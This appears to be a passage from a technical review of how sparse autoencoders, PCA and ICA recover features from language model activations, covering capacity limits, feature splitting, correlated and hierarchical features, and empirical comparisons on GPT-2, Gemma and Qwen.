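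d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

so the number of dimensions grows only in proportion to k. For 4,096 features in 768 dimensions, with ε = 0.5 and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the formula allows seven active features. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, it allows 26. The formula is conservative, so the true limits are somewhat higher. But it assumes that the directions are random and unrelated to which features occur together, and training may arrange them quite differently.

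### Estimating the number of features

These capacity results don't give the number of features a particular layer encodes. That number depends on what counts as encoding a feature. Shi and colleagues count the features that a given type of decoder can recover to a given accuracy. In their one-dimensional example, the count is two for the nonlinear decoder and zero for a linear one that has to explain more than half of the variance. The number can also depend on the network's width. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) finds that the number of features represented in a toy model of superposition rises steadily with width until the model represents them all.

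In 2022, Conjecture, an AI safety company, made an early attempt to count features. Its researchers first built artificial activations from known features, using 512 random directions in 256 dimensions. About five features were active at a time, some more often than others, and some were correlated. The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients, and compared each true direction with the most similar direction in the dictionary. The autoencoders recovered the features almost completely when the dictionary had between one and eight times as many directions as features.

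Since a dictionary somewhat larger than necessary did little harm, the remaining task was to find out when it was large enough. The researchers proposed three signs:

- **Dead units.** Some dictionary directions are never active. In the artificial data, these almost never appeared until the dictionary was larger than the true number of features, unless the sparsity penalty was too high.
- **A plateau in the loss.** With a large enough dictionary, the reconstruction error stays roughly constant over a range of sparsity penalties.
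- **Agreement with larger dictionaries.** Two dictionaries that have both found the true features should contain the same directions, whereas wrong dictionaries can differ in many ways.

The third sign can mislead even in the artificial data. Some dictionaries with half the true number of directions agreed well with larger ones, perhaps because the smaller dictionaries had learned only the most frequent features.

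The researchers then applied all three methods to a small language model with 31 million parameters. Dead units suggested about 100,000 features. The loss had no clear plateau to base an estimate on, and the agreement between dictionaries didn't follow the pattern seen in the artificial data. The researchers later suspected they had not trained the autoencoders for long enough.

Later work suggests that dead units are an unreliable guide to the number of features. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with a million directions on attention outputs from Llama 3.1 8B, and up to 87 per cent of the directions were dead. By Conjecture's reasoning, the activations would contain about 130,000 features. When the researchers started the directions within the subspace where the activations vary most, and used an optimiser that updates only the active directions, fewer than 1 per cent were dead, which would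 imply nearly a million features in the same activations.

### What happens as the dictionary grows

Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error declines smoothly as the dictionary grows. According to Shi and colleagues, the error for GPT-2 Small follows a power law with an exponent of about −0.26, plus a constant, so each doubling of the dictionary removes about a sixth of the error above that constant. The curve has no bend that would mark the true number of features. If a layer had a definite number, one might expect the error to stop falling once the dictionary reached that size.

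As dictionaries grow, several more specific directions often replace a single one, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, a direction for apostrophes may split into directions for apostrophes in different contexts. The larger dictionary may have found finer features that the model uses, but splitting can also occur when the model has no finer features.

Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues that demonstrates this. The data came from two round Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions, so the only two features were membership of one cloud or the other. Yet a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed directions achieved a better combination of reconstruction and sparsity than the best dictionary with two, except at the highest sparsity penalties tested. The larger dictionary can also approximate where a point lies within its cloud, and this lowers the training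 loss even though the position is only noise.

The same researchers found splitting in GPT-2 Small. One task requires the model to track which of two positions a name occupies. A single on-off feature would be enough, but the SAE spread this information over at least ten directions, which were active on small, mostly separate groups of prompts with no obvious meaning.

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find canonical units, which they define as a unique and complete set of features that cannot be broken down further. When they added directions from a larger SAE to a smaller one that had no close match for them, the smaller SAE's mean squared error fell by about 10 per cent, so its dictionary had been incomplete.

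They also trained a second SAE, with only 2,304 directions, on the 49,152 dictionary directions of a GPT-2 SAE. Using about four of its directions for each original one, the second SAE explained 55 per cent of the variance of the originals. Many of the original directions therefore seem to be combinations of simpler ones. A sparsity penalty encourages such combinations, because using one direction for "red triangle" incurs a smaller penalty than using "red" and "triangle" together. As Shi and colleagues note, the experiment covered only the dictionary's directions, not how the model uses them, so it can't show whether the model itself works with the combinations or with their parts.

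## What sparse and correlated features do to PCA and ICA

Even if a layer had a dimension for every feature, whether PCA and ICA worked would depend on how the features are distributed. Interpretability researchers usually expect features to be sparse, meaning that each is active on only a few inputs. Sparse features may or may not be independent, because sparsity describes how often a single feature is active and independence describes how features relate to each other.

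Suppose that two on-off features are each active on 10 per cent of tokens. If they are independent, they are active together on 1 per cent of tokens and their correlation is 0. If they are never active together, their correlation is −0.11. If they are active together on 5 per cent of tokens, it is 0.44. Each feature has the same distribution in all three cases, so measuring each feature's sparsity cannot distinguish them.

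Mutual exclusion matters less as features become rarer. Two independent features that are each active on 0.2 per cent of tokens coincide on only four tokens in a million. If they were mutually exclusive instead, their correlation would be only −0.002. Positive correlations have no such limit, because two rare features can still always occur together.

### Independent sparse features suit ICA

Let a feature be active with probability p, and let its active values follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance v. Its variance is then pv and the average of its fourth power is 3pv², so its excess kurtosis is

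3/p − 3

The excess kurtosis is 27 for p = 0.1 and 1,497 for p = 0.002. An on-off feature has about a third as much excess kurtosis when p is small, because its active values don't vary.

If independent features all have unit variance and excess kurtosis κ, a weighted sum of them has excess kurtosis κΣw⁴, where the squares of the weights w add up to 1. An equal blend of a hundred features therefore has a hundredth of the excess kurtosis of one. With 10,000 features and p = 0.002, a typical random direction has an excess kurtosis of only 0.45, compared with 1,497 for a single feature. Independent sparse features are close to an ideal case for ICA if the data contain enough examples of each. A million tokens contain about 2,000 examples of a feature with p = 0.002, but only about one of a feature with p = 0.000001.

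Liu and Han found that the decoder directions of public SAEs are much more non-Gaussian than random directions, although SAE training doesn't directly reward non-Gaussianity. This supports the link between sparse features and high kurtosis, but it isn't evidence of independence, since dependent sparse features also have high kurtosis.

### PCA needs many features to be active at once

The high kurtosis that helps ICA makes the argument for PCA weaker, because that argument treats each mixture y_i = (As)_i as Gaussian. In a lemma, Isomura and Toyoizumi calculate how far a pair of mixtures y departs from a Gaussian. They use the characteristic function, the average of exp(iτᵀy), which determines the whole distribution. If C is the covariance of the pair, its logarithm is approximately

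−½ τᵀCτ + κ(τᵀτ)²/(8N_s)

A Gaussian has only the first term. The second is a correction that vanishes as N_s grows if κ stays fixed, but κ is large when features are rare. For the sparse features above,

κ/N_s ≈ 3/(pN_s)

and pN_s is the average number of features active at once. This number determines the size of the correction, and the total number of features drops out.

Isomura and Toyoizumi tested evenly spread and truncated normal sources, so applying their lemma to sparse features is an extrapolation. With 10,000 features, of which 20 are active on average, κ is 1,497 and κ/N_s is 0.15. With 10,000 evenly spread sources, κ is −1.2 and κ/N_s is −0.00012, about 1,250 times smaller in magnitude. By this ratio, 10,000 sparse features are no better than eight evenly spread sources. A million features with 20 active on average would also give 0.15.

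For the step function with unlimited measurements, the scale error is about (κ + 2)/(4N_s), or 0.04, while the general error formula predicts 0.00005. An error of 0.04 is moderate, since each feature still has a correlation of about 0.98 with its estimate.

If exactly one feature is active at a time, the mixtures are far from Gaussian and the step function removes all information about the feature's strength. PCA and ICA can still determine which feature is active and whether it is positive or negative, which gives a correlation of 0.80. With enough measurements, the method can therefore find the right features even when the Gaussian approximation fails completely.

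### Features that are never negative

The lemma also assumes that the sources are symmetric around zero. Most SAEs treat features as non-negative, as does *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026). Such features are skewed and have averages above zero.

An on-off feature with p = 0.002 has a skewness of about 22. If all the mixing weights were equal, a mixture of 10,000 such features would have a skewness of 0.22, a substantial departure from a Gaussian. With random weights of both signs, most of the skewness cancels, leaving a typical value of about 0.009. Because the features have nonzero averages, they also shift each mixture's mean, typically by 0.045 standard deviations. For features that are active half the time, the typical shift would be a full standard deviation.

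Rare non-negative features violate the symmetry assumption, but this does little harm when the weights are random, because random weights tend to cancel the skewness. Trained weights might not have the same effect. Skewness can even help ICA, because it shows which end of each axis is active.

### The dispute over independence and sparsity

Researchers in brain imaging have disagreed about whether ICA works because components are independent or because they are sparse. *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence* (Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues, 2009) covers two popular algorithms, FastICA and InfoMax. Functional MRI (fMRI) measures blood flow in small volumes of the brain called voxels. Each component is a map of activity, and the voxels are the samples.

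Their simulations used two maps of 100 by 100 voxels, each with a rectangle of raised activity. Moving one rectangle changed the overlap between the rectangles without changing the distribution of values in either map. When the rectangles covered 15 and 20 per cent of the area, the maps were independent if the overlap was 3 per cent. In one version of this test, both algorithms failed on the independent maps but succeeded when the rectangles didn't overlap. When the rectangles covered 4 and 5 per cent, both algorithms worked at every overlap tested.

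Daubechies and colleagues also ran an experiment in which three people watched two flashing wedges. One arrangement of the wedges was designed to make the two activity maps independent within the part of the brain that responded to the full display. Extending the analysis to the whole brain made the maps sparser and no longer independent, but recovery improved in most cases. The researchers concluded that sparsity mattered more than independence.

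Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, replied that FastICA and InfoMax failed because of the shape of the components' distributions. The components they failed to separate had distributions with two peaks and almost no excess kurtosis, but both algorithms, as Daubechies and colleagues used them, expect a single peak and heavy tails.

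To test this, Calhoun and colleagues generated independent sources with the same distributions and added a case with very large active areas. They also tried ICA-EBM, an algorithm that adapts to many kinds of distribution. In the table, an error of 0 is perfect and anything below 0.1 is good.

| Active area | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | FastICA error | ICA-EBM error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (4 and 5%) | 0.88, 0.81 | 0.038 | 0.039 |
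| Medium (15 and 20%) | 0.26, 0.09 | 0.146 | 0.049 |
| Large (48 and 50%) | 0.00, 0.08 | 0.310 | 0.009 |
| Very large | 5.64, 5.64 | 0.018 | 0.015 |

FastICA did best with the very large areas, which are the least sparse by Daubechies and colleagues' definition. ICA-EBM separated the sources in every case. In another of the original examples, ICA had separated components described as both Gaussian and sparse. Calhoun and colleagues showed that these components were mixtures of two Gaussians with different variances and had an excess kurtosis above 3, so they had the non-Gaussianity that ICA relies on.

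The reply explains the simulated failures convincingly. But all the sources in the table were independent, so these results can't show how much dependence ICA tolerates. Calhoun and colleagues also did not repeat the experiment with the wedges. Part of the disagreement is about how to define sparsity, which, as Calhoun and colleagues point out, depends on where one places zero. In a map with a very large active area, the inactive voxels are the rare ones, so the map is sparse if one measures from the active level.

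Both groups accept that ICA can sometimes separate dependent components, so if ICA finds sensible features in a language model, that is weak evidence that the features are independent. If ICA fails, the cause may be a mismatch between the algorithm and the features' distributions.

### Correlated features

ICA's outputs are always uncorrelated, because whitening removes all correlations and the rotation that follows can't restore them. If the true features are correlated, ICA's outputs can't match all of them exactly.

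Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, worked out how close uncorrelated outputs can come to a set of correlated variables. If P is the variables' correlation matrix, the correlations between outputs and variables form the matrix QP^½, where Q is a rotation or reflection. The average match is best when Q is the identity. The result also applies to hidden features if the activation is an invertible linear mixture of them. For two features with correlation ρ, the best match is

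(√(1 + ρ) + √(1 − ρ))/2

for each feature. This is 0.97 for ρ = 0.5 and 0.85 for ρ = 0.9. At 0.9, each output also has a correlation of 0.53 with the wrong feature. Alternatively, one output can match its feature perfectly, but the other then reaches only √(1 − ρ²), which is 0.87 for ρ = 0.5 and 0.44 for ρ = 0.9.

These are upper limits, and ICA may not reach them. If two rare on-off features have a correlation of 0.5, each is active half the time when the other is. The data then contain three equally common kinds of active point: the first feature alone, the second alone, and both together. After whitening, these points lie at equal distances from the inactive point, in directions each 60 degrees from the next. The kurtosis is the same along every axis, so ICA based on kurtosis can't distinguish the axes.

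Below a correlation of 0.5, the total kurtosis of the two outputs is highest at the symmetric solution, which gives the best average match. Above 0.5, it is highest when one output is the sum of the two features and the other is their difference, so ICA finds one component that represents the pair and another that distinguishes its members. At ρ = 0.9, the sum has a correlation of 0.97 with each feature, while the difference has a correlation of only 0.22 in absolute value with each.

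### Parents and children

Hierarchy is a common source of correlation. In the simplest case, a parent feature such as "sport" is active whenever a child feature such as "tennis" is. If tennis accounts for a quarter of all mentions of sport, the correlation is about 0.5. This is the same as in the previous example, but ICA behaves differently.

There are now only two kinds of active point, sport without tennis and sport with tennis. They never occur together, which for rare features is almost the same as being independent. ICA therefore returns one component that matches tennis exactly and another for sport without tennis, which has a correlation of 0.87 with the true sport feature. Sparse autoencoders can make a similar substitution, known as feature absorption.

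ICA can also miss the parent feature. If every mention of sport concerns exactly one of ten equally common sports, ICA returns ten components, one for each sport. None represents sport in general, and the closest one has a correlation of 0.32 with the general sport feature.

### Which correlations PCA tolerates

PCA still finds the right subspace when features are correlated, unless the correlation is extreme. In the step-function example with 100 sources and 10,000 measurements, a typical source direction has a variance of 64. If two sources have a correlation of 0.9, the variance along their difference falls to about 6.4, still well above the noise variance of about 0.4. At a correlation of 0.99 it falls to 0.64, and PCA begins to lose the direction that distinguishes the two sources. If two features always occur together in the same proportion, no method can separate them.

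Weak correlations within a large group of features have a different effect. Suppose that one document in ten is about medicine, and that 500 medical features are each active on 2 per cent of the tokens in those documents and nowhere else. Within a medical document, the features are independent. Across all documents, any two are active together ten times as often as they would be if independent, although their correlation is only about 0.018. These correlations make the variance along the features' sum ten times what it would be without them, so PCA may rank the topic of medicine above any single feature. A set of uncorrelated outputs could still match every feature with a correlation above 0.99.

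Isomura and Toyoizumi allow sources to be dependent only through higher-order correlations, which can remain even when ordinary correlations are zero, and only if these higher-order correlations average out in large systems. They suggest that this allowance could help identify the hidden states of nonlinear systems that change over time.

The average doesn't vanish if something affects all the features together. Suppose that half the tokens in a text have 10 active features, the other half have 30, and all active values are the same size. The length of s then varies between tokens no matter how many features there are. With the step function, which discards this length, the error would be about 0.07 even with unlimited measurements.

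### Evidence of dependence in language models

There is reason to expect the features in text to depend on each other. Peng and colleagues give the example of a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal in the Wimbledon final, which should activate features for tennis, each player, a championship match and an event in England. These features surely occur together more often than chance would predict.

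They also tested whether models represent both levels of a hierarchy. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 directions on two large embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors. For three hierarchies, based on prefixes, geography and species, recovery at every level was best with one of the two largest dictionaries. This suggests that parent features have their own directions alongside those of their children. In that situation, ICA replaces a parent with what its children leave over.

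According to *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), negative correlations are common throughout language. Many words and topics do exclude one another, but the resulting correlations are tiny for rare features and matter more for features that are often active.

*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) links strong contextual correlations in language model activations to dictionaries with heavily overlapping directions. Such overlap violates standard assumptions of sparse recovery. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) argues that standard SAE encoders favour uncorrelated features, because they select all the active directions in one step and overlapping directions would interfere. Co-occurrence rates computed from SAE codes may therefore understate the dependence between the model's own features.

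### Dependence across tokens

Features also depend on what came earlier in the text. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in two models, after an SAE feature had been active, the signal along its direction faded more slowly in natural documents than in shuffled text.

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) measured the same kind of dependence for whole activations. Projecting an activation onto the span of the activations from the preceding 500 tokens captured up to 80 per cent of its variance. Some of this is expected by chance, since 500 random directions would capture about 22 per cent in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma 2 2B. They also found that the activations' intrinsic dimension, a rough measure of how many variables are needed to describe them, rose steadily with position in the text, but stayed almost constant in artificial data whose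 statistics didn't change with position.

Dependence between tokens mainly reduces the information in a sample. If a feature typically stays active for 50 tokens, 2,000 active tokens represent only about 40 separate occasions. This dependence doesn't by itself invalidate ICA, whose theory concerns the distribution of a single activation. The rise in intrinsic dimension is a bigger problem. If more features are active later in a text, their overall size varies between tokens, and this variation doesn't average out.

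Lubana and colleagues argue that SAEs assume none of this structure exists. The usual training objective computes a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty for each token separately, then adds them up. Minimising it amounts to finding the most probable codes under a prior that draws each token's code independently from the same distribution. Under that prior, the typical number of active features is therefore also the same at every position.

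Ignoring dependence between features does no harm if each activation determines its own code. A fixed limit on the number of active directions is a greater risk, because it may be too low for tokens late in a text. In a toy model with five features, *Sparse but Wrong* shows that an SAE with too low a limit mixes correlated features together. When one feature was correlated with the other four, the SAE added some of that feature to the directions it learned for the others if the correlation was positive, and subtracted some if it was negative. With the right limit and positive correlations, the SAE learned all five features perfectly.

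Lubana and colleagues propose a method that splits each activation into a part predicted from earlier tokens and a sparse new part, and assumes independence over time only for the new part. They used a similarity score between 0 and 1 to compare codes from this method and from three ordinary SAEs with the slow-changing and fast-changing parts of Gemma 2 2B's activations. The SAE codes scored 0.54 on the fast part and 0.35 to 0.37 on the slow part, while the predicted code scored 0.75 on the slow part. So ordinary SAE codes capture less of the information that persists through a passage than the predicted code does.

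A similar change of assumption leads to a theorem. Song, Sun and colleagues, in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, model the activation at token t as x_t = Az_t, with features that follow

z_t = Σ B_τ z_{t−τ} + M z_t + ε_t

Features can depend on features at earlier tokens, through the matrices B_τ, and on other features at the same token, through M. Only the innovations ε_t, the parts of the features that these influences don't explain, must be independent, and at most one of them may be Gaussian.

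If features don't influence each other within a token, subtracting the best prediction from earlier tokens leaves Aε_t, an ordinary linear mixture that ICA can separate. Song and colleagues prove that if they do, the data still determine the innovations up to order and sign, but determine the features only up to an invertible linear map. Recovering individual features requires a further condition on M, for example that every feature that influences others at the same token is the only same-token influence on at least one of them. The theorem also requires the columns of A to be linearly independent, so it doesn't apply to a layer with more features than dimensions.

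## What ICA finds in language model activations

Language model activations probably violate several of the conditions under which PCA and ICA provably recover hidden sources. ICA still returns a set of directions, and researchers have examined which inputs activate them.

### The 2023 comparison with sparse autoencoders

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) compared SAEs with PCA, ICA, random directions and the activation's own coordinate axes. The comparison used Pythia-70M, a small language model whose activations have 512 dimensions.

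An automated procedure from OpenAI scored each direction. GPT-4 read five text fragments on which the direction was highly active and wrote a short explanation, such as "legal terms and court case references". GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the direction's activation on each token of ten other fragments, five on which it was highly active and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The first five directions of one sparse autoencoder scored between −0.11 and 0.57.

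Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 directions per method. In the early layers, the SAE's directions scored far higher than all the others, but this advantage shrank in later layers. ICA was about level with the SAE in layer 4, and the SAE's lead in the final layer was minimal. Overall, ICA was the best alternative to the SAE. They attributed this to ICA's search for non-Gaussian directions, since directions with higher kurtosis tended to score slightly higher.

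The SAE may have had an unfair advantage because its directions count as active only above a learned threshold, whereas a PCA or ICA direction is active on about half of all inputs. Allowing only the few strongest PCA and ICA components to be active at once closed only a small part of the gap.

This comparison is now mostly of historical interest, and its ICA baseline may have been weak. Because ICA converged slowly, the researchers fitted it on only about 4 million activations, while the SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million. Liu and Han point out in *ICA Lens* (June 2026) that the code used scikit-learn's standard FastICA, which often fails to converge on language model activations. If it stopped before converging in the 2023 comparison, the directions it returned were not the ones ICA is meant to find. Liu and Han did not repeat the comparison on Pythia, so it is unclear how much a better fit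 would have raised ICA's score.

### Making FastICA converge

Liu and Han propose ICA as a cheap first look at a model. Each SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection, was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Their ICA fits use one million activations per layer, from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. The procedure for each layer is:

1. Divide every activation by its length, to limit the effect of outliers, and subtract the mean.
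2. Whiten the result, keeping all dimensions at first.
3. Run FastICA on a GPU, updating all components together and recording how much each one changes in each iteration.
4. Accept the layer if every component's change falls below 0.0001. In standard versions of FastICA, this means that the direction moves by less than one degree. If some components don't settle, accept the layer anyway if 95 per cent of them do, and mark the rest as unstable.
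5. If the layer still fails, halve the number of components and start again, stopping at 16.

The table shows how many of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers passed with and without these changes.

| Activations | Raw, strict rule | Normalised, strict rule | Raw, 95% rule | Normalised, 95% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
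| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

With a million activations, the number of accepted layers rose from 2 to 10, and total iterations fell by 21.5 per cent. Normalisation alone raised the number of accepted layers to 8. The other two passed only because of the looser rule, so they still contain components that hadn't converged.

Convergence is weak evidence that the components are correct. With normalised activations, ICA converged on nine layers using only 1,000 activations, barely more than GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions. With so few points, ICA can find strongly non-Gaussian directions in pure noise. A million activations is much safer, but may not be enough for the larger models. Ricci and colleagues found that FastICA needs about d² samples for d dimensions on photographs. If the same holds for language model activations, Gemma 2 2B, with 2,304 dimensions, would need about 5.3 million.

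The fits also don't test Isomura and Toyoizumi's theorem, which requires PCA to discard the directions with little variance. Liu and Han start with every direction and drop some only when FastICA fails to converge, not because they found a spectral gap. Normalisation also introduces some dependence between the features. If an activation is a linear mixture of features, dividing it by its length divides every feature value by the same number, which depends on how strong the other features are.

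### What the components respond to

ICA's components had even higher kurtosis than the decoder directions of public SAEs, which confirms that the optimisation worked. Among 50 randomly chosen components from GPT-2 Small, excess kurtosis ranged from −1.1 to 298, with a median of about 24.

Liu and Han also measured how much text it takes to activate each component. They took tokens on which a component was highly active, removed the earlier text, and restored it one token at a time until the component was again among the 15 strongest. For many components, the token alone was enough, especially in early layers. Others required more than ten tokens, and these were often most common in the middle layers.

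Components with higher kurtosis usually needed less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. This may explain the correlation between kurtosis and interpretability scores reported in 2023, since a component that responds to one word is rarely active and easy to describe from a few examples. Selecting for high kurtosis may therefore favour simple, local features over equally real features that depend on a longer passage.

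Liu and Han tested whether people could interpret the components by randomly selecting 50 from each model, excluding any that hadn't converged. Annotators looked at examples, proposed a label, and wrote new sentences to test it. For example, a GPT-2 component labelled "after" scored −22.7 on that word in "The puppy ran after the ball", but +1.5 when "through" replaced it. The sign of an ICA component is arbitrary, so a large negative score also counts as strong activity. A component in a later layer responded to advice about video games, scoring 21.5 on a sentence about when to fight but only 0.2 on a similarly built sentence about when to leave a dinner.

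| Model | High confidence | Medium | Low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Of the 150 components, 54 responded mainly to particular words and 33 to short phrases. Others responded to sentence structure, topics, spelling and repetition. A second annotator tested the 127 high-confidence labels with new sentences and judged 121 supported and 6 partly supported. This annotator could see the original labels, so the check was not blind.

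The audit is good evidence that most of the components have a describable meaning. It doesn't compare them with SAE features, PCA components or random directions under the same procedure, so it doesn't show that ICA is better than these alternatives.

It also cannot establish that the components are the model's true features. For example, ICA can replace a model's sport feature with a component for every sport except tennis. An annotator who saw examples about football and swimming would probably label it "sport" with high confidence, and most test sentences would fit the label. Testing whether ICA recovers the true features would require data with known features, and Liu and Han did not run such a test.

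In Liu and Han's comparison of individual sentences, one ICA component in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small was active on "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", while the strongest SAE features mostly peaked on one or two tokens. Liu and Han interpret such components as broad contextual factors. The model may have a single feature for finance, but the component could also be a blend of narrower features, because ICA has to merge or omit some if this layer has more than 768 features.

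### Probing and intervention

Liu and Han also ran two tests from SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders. The first, sparse probing, measures how well a few components can predict a category, such as news articles about world affairs. It selects the k components whose average values differ most between these articles and others, then trains a linear classifier on those k components alone. Liu and Han split each ICA and PCA component into a positive and a negative half so that the classifier could use either half separately.

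ICA was competitive with public SAEs and consistently better than PCA when results were averaged over eight datasets and two layers per model. It also beat ITDA, a method that builds a dictionary with little training. In one layer of Gemma, it beat SAEs with smaller dictionaries.

PCA and ICA carry the same information when all their components are kept, because ICA rotates the whitened PCA components. ICA's advantage over PCA therefore means that it concentrates the information about a category in fewer components. We would expect this if ICA's directions were closer to the features, but a mixture of several features related to world affairs could predict the category just as well.

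In the second test, targeted probe perturbation, the benchmark trains a classifier for each category. It then changes the activations by setting the N components most associated with one category to zero, and measures the effect on every classifier. If the components are good, this should have a large effect on that category's classifier and little effect on the others.

ICA did better than the public SAEs when N, the number of directions the test removes, was small or medium. At larger N, the SAEs caught up and sometimes overtook it. At N = 500, the test removes about a third of the 1,536 half-components in a full GPT-2 Small ICA fit, so damage to other categories is hard to avoid. The public SAE for the same model has around 30,000 directions, so removing 500 takes out less than 2 per cent of them.

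Liu and Han warn against relying on this test alone. They cite Chanin (2026), who found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that the test's results can depend heavily on the benchmark's settings.

### Overlap with SAE directions

If ICA and SAEs both recovered the true features, their directions should agree. For each ICA component, Liu and Han found the SAE decoder direction with the largest cosine similarity, ignoring sign. A cosine of 1 means that the directions are identical, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. The values for the components in the human audit were:

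| Model | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

The typical cosine of 0.44 is well above chance, since a random direction in 768 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.15 with the closest of 30,000 other random directions. But it is still far from a match, because at that cosine the SAE direction accounts for only 19 per cent of the ICA direction's squared length.

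Liu and Han also checked whether the nearest SAE feature was active on the token where the ICA component was strongest. It was active for all six of the median and highest examples in the table, but not for the three lowest.

No component in the audit had a cosine above 0.75, so for most of them, either ICA's direction is not a true feature, or the SAE missed the feature or learned the wrong direction for it. The comparison can't show which method is wrong. Even close agreement would be only moderate evidence of recovery, because both methods favour rarely active directions and could make the same mistakes.

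Liu and Han present ICA as a complement to SAEs, not a replacement. Besides the limit on the number of components, they note that they studied only the residual stream, not the outputs of attention or MLP blocks. As a next step, they suggest versions of ICA that allow more components than dimensions.

### Whether the components repeat

FastICA starts from random directions, so different runs can produce different components. The tutorial *Introduction fastICA with icasso stabilisation* therefore recommends running it several times and measuring how stable each component is across runs. Liu and Han report neither this test nor a comparison of components fitted on different samples of text. Their stability flags indicate only that a component stopped changing within one run.

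Their later releases don't settle the matter either. *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b* contains fits with all 2,304 components for every layer, all from one random sample of tokens. Each fit ran for exactly 50 iterations, which suggests that the fits stopped at a fixed limit rather than when they converged. Liu and Han have also released a fit for Qwen 3.5 2B on a second dataset, but they haven't compared its components with those from the first.

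An earlier experiment by Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) gives some reason for concern. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* borrowed a method from brain imaging and treated each component as a group of neurons that are active together. For each of four kinds of text, the researchers extracted ten reference components from 100 samples combined. They then ran ICA separately on each of another 100 samples and looked for components that resembled the references. They counted two components as similar if more than a fifth of their combined neurons belonged to both.

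Across the four kinds of text, there were 2,716 matches in GPT-2, 648 in Qwen2.5-3B and only 19 in ChatGLM3-6B. The researchers suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten components from a short text are not enough to find the same groups again. That is plausible, but a single short text also gives ICA very little data. The low counts show that agreement between fits can't be assumed, but with so little data they don't show that fits on a million activations would disagree. The related method *FNF* (2026) relies on some agreement, since it compares ICA components to decide whether two models belong to the same family.

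The best evidence that ICA finds similar components from one run to the next comes from word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word. Musil and Mareček (2022), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, ran ICA twice on the same 512-dimensional embeddings. A large proportion of the components in one run correlated strongly with exactly one component in the other. On average, about 360 components had their strongest words mainly on one side and seemed meaningful, while about 160 were more evenly spread and seemed to be mostly noise.

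In a test of interpretability, people saw five words, four of them from one end of a component, and had to pick the one that didn't belong. They succeeded 42 per cent of the time with ICA and 31 per cent with the original coordinates, against 20 per cent for guessing. Even perfect components would score far below 100 per cent, because the test covered both ends of each component and most have a meaning at only one.

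Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, compared embeddings trained separately on seven languages. They ran ICA on each language's embeddings separately and used translations only to pair the resulting axes. Many axes had the same meaning in every language, such as first names, ships and the sea, or plants. PCA's axes matched much less well. ICA's axes also partly matched those from BERT, an early language model, and from several image models. This is stronger evidence than agreement between two runs on the same data, because the embeddings came from different texts. Agreement may be weaker for language model activations, since ICA closed only part of the gap in Nelson and colleagues' comparison of two Pythia models.

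Even for word embeddings, the agreement between languages is far from complete. When Yamagiwa and colleagues used the matched axes to translate English words into five other languages, the nearest word was correct 19 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for PCA. A linear map fitted directly to pairs of translated words reached 85 per cent. A linear map can therefore capture most of the structure the languages share, but ICA finds the right axes for only part of it.

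## What guarantees sparse dictionary methods have

Researchers use sparse dictionaries because a layer may encode more features than it has dimensions, a case PCA and ICA can't handle. Isomura and Toyoizumi's theorem doesn't extend to this case, because sparse dictionaries solve a different problem under different assumptions.

### Why the theorem doesn't carry over

| | PCA followed by ICA | Sparse dictionary |
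|---|---|---|
| Mixing | Nonlinear, with random weights and a strong linear part | Linear, x = Dz, perhaps with a little noise |
| Number of sources | Far smaller than the number of dimensions | Can be larger than the number of dimensions |
| Source statistics | Independent and non-Gaussian, with many contributing to each measurement | Only a few active at once, in varied combinations |
| Reading out the sources | One linear map | A nonlinear search for the sparse code |
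| Algorithm | An eigenvalue decomposition, then a rotation | A joint search for directions and codes, which can get stuck |

The proof fails when there are more sources than dimensions, because the rotation that ICA undoes needs as many dimensions as sources. With 10,000 features in 768 dimensions, the feature directions still overlap after whitening, and no rotation can separate them. For a step function and a rotation for B, the leakage term of the error formula would be 0.57 × 10,000/768, or about 7.4 times a feature's variance. The formula isn't valid in this case, but the number gives a rough idea of how far the case is outside the formula's range.

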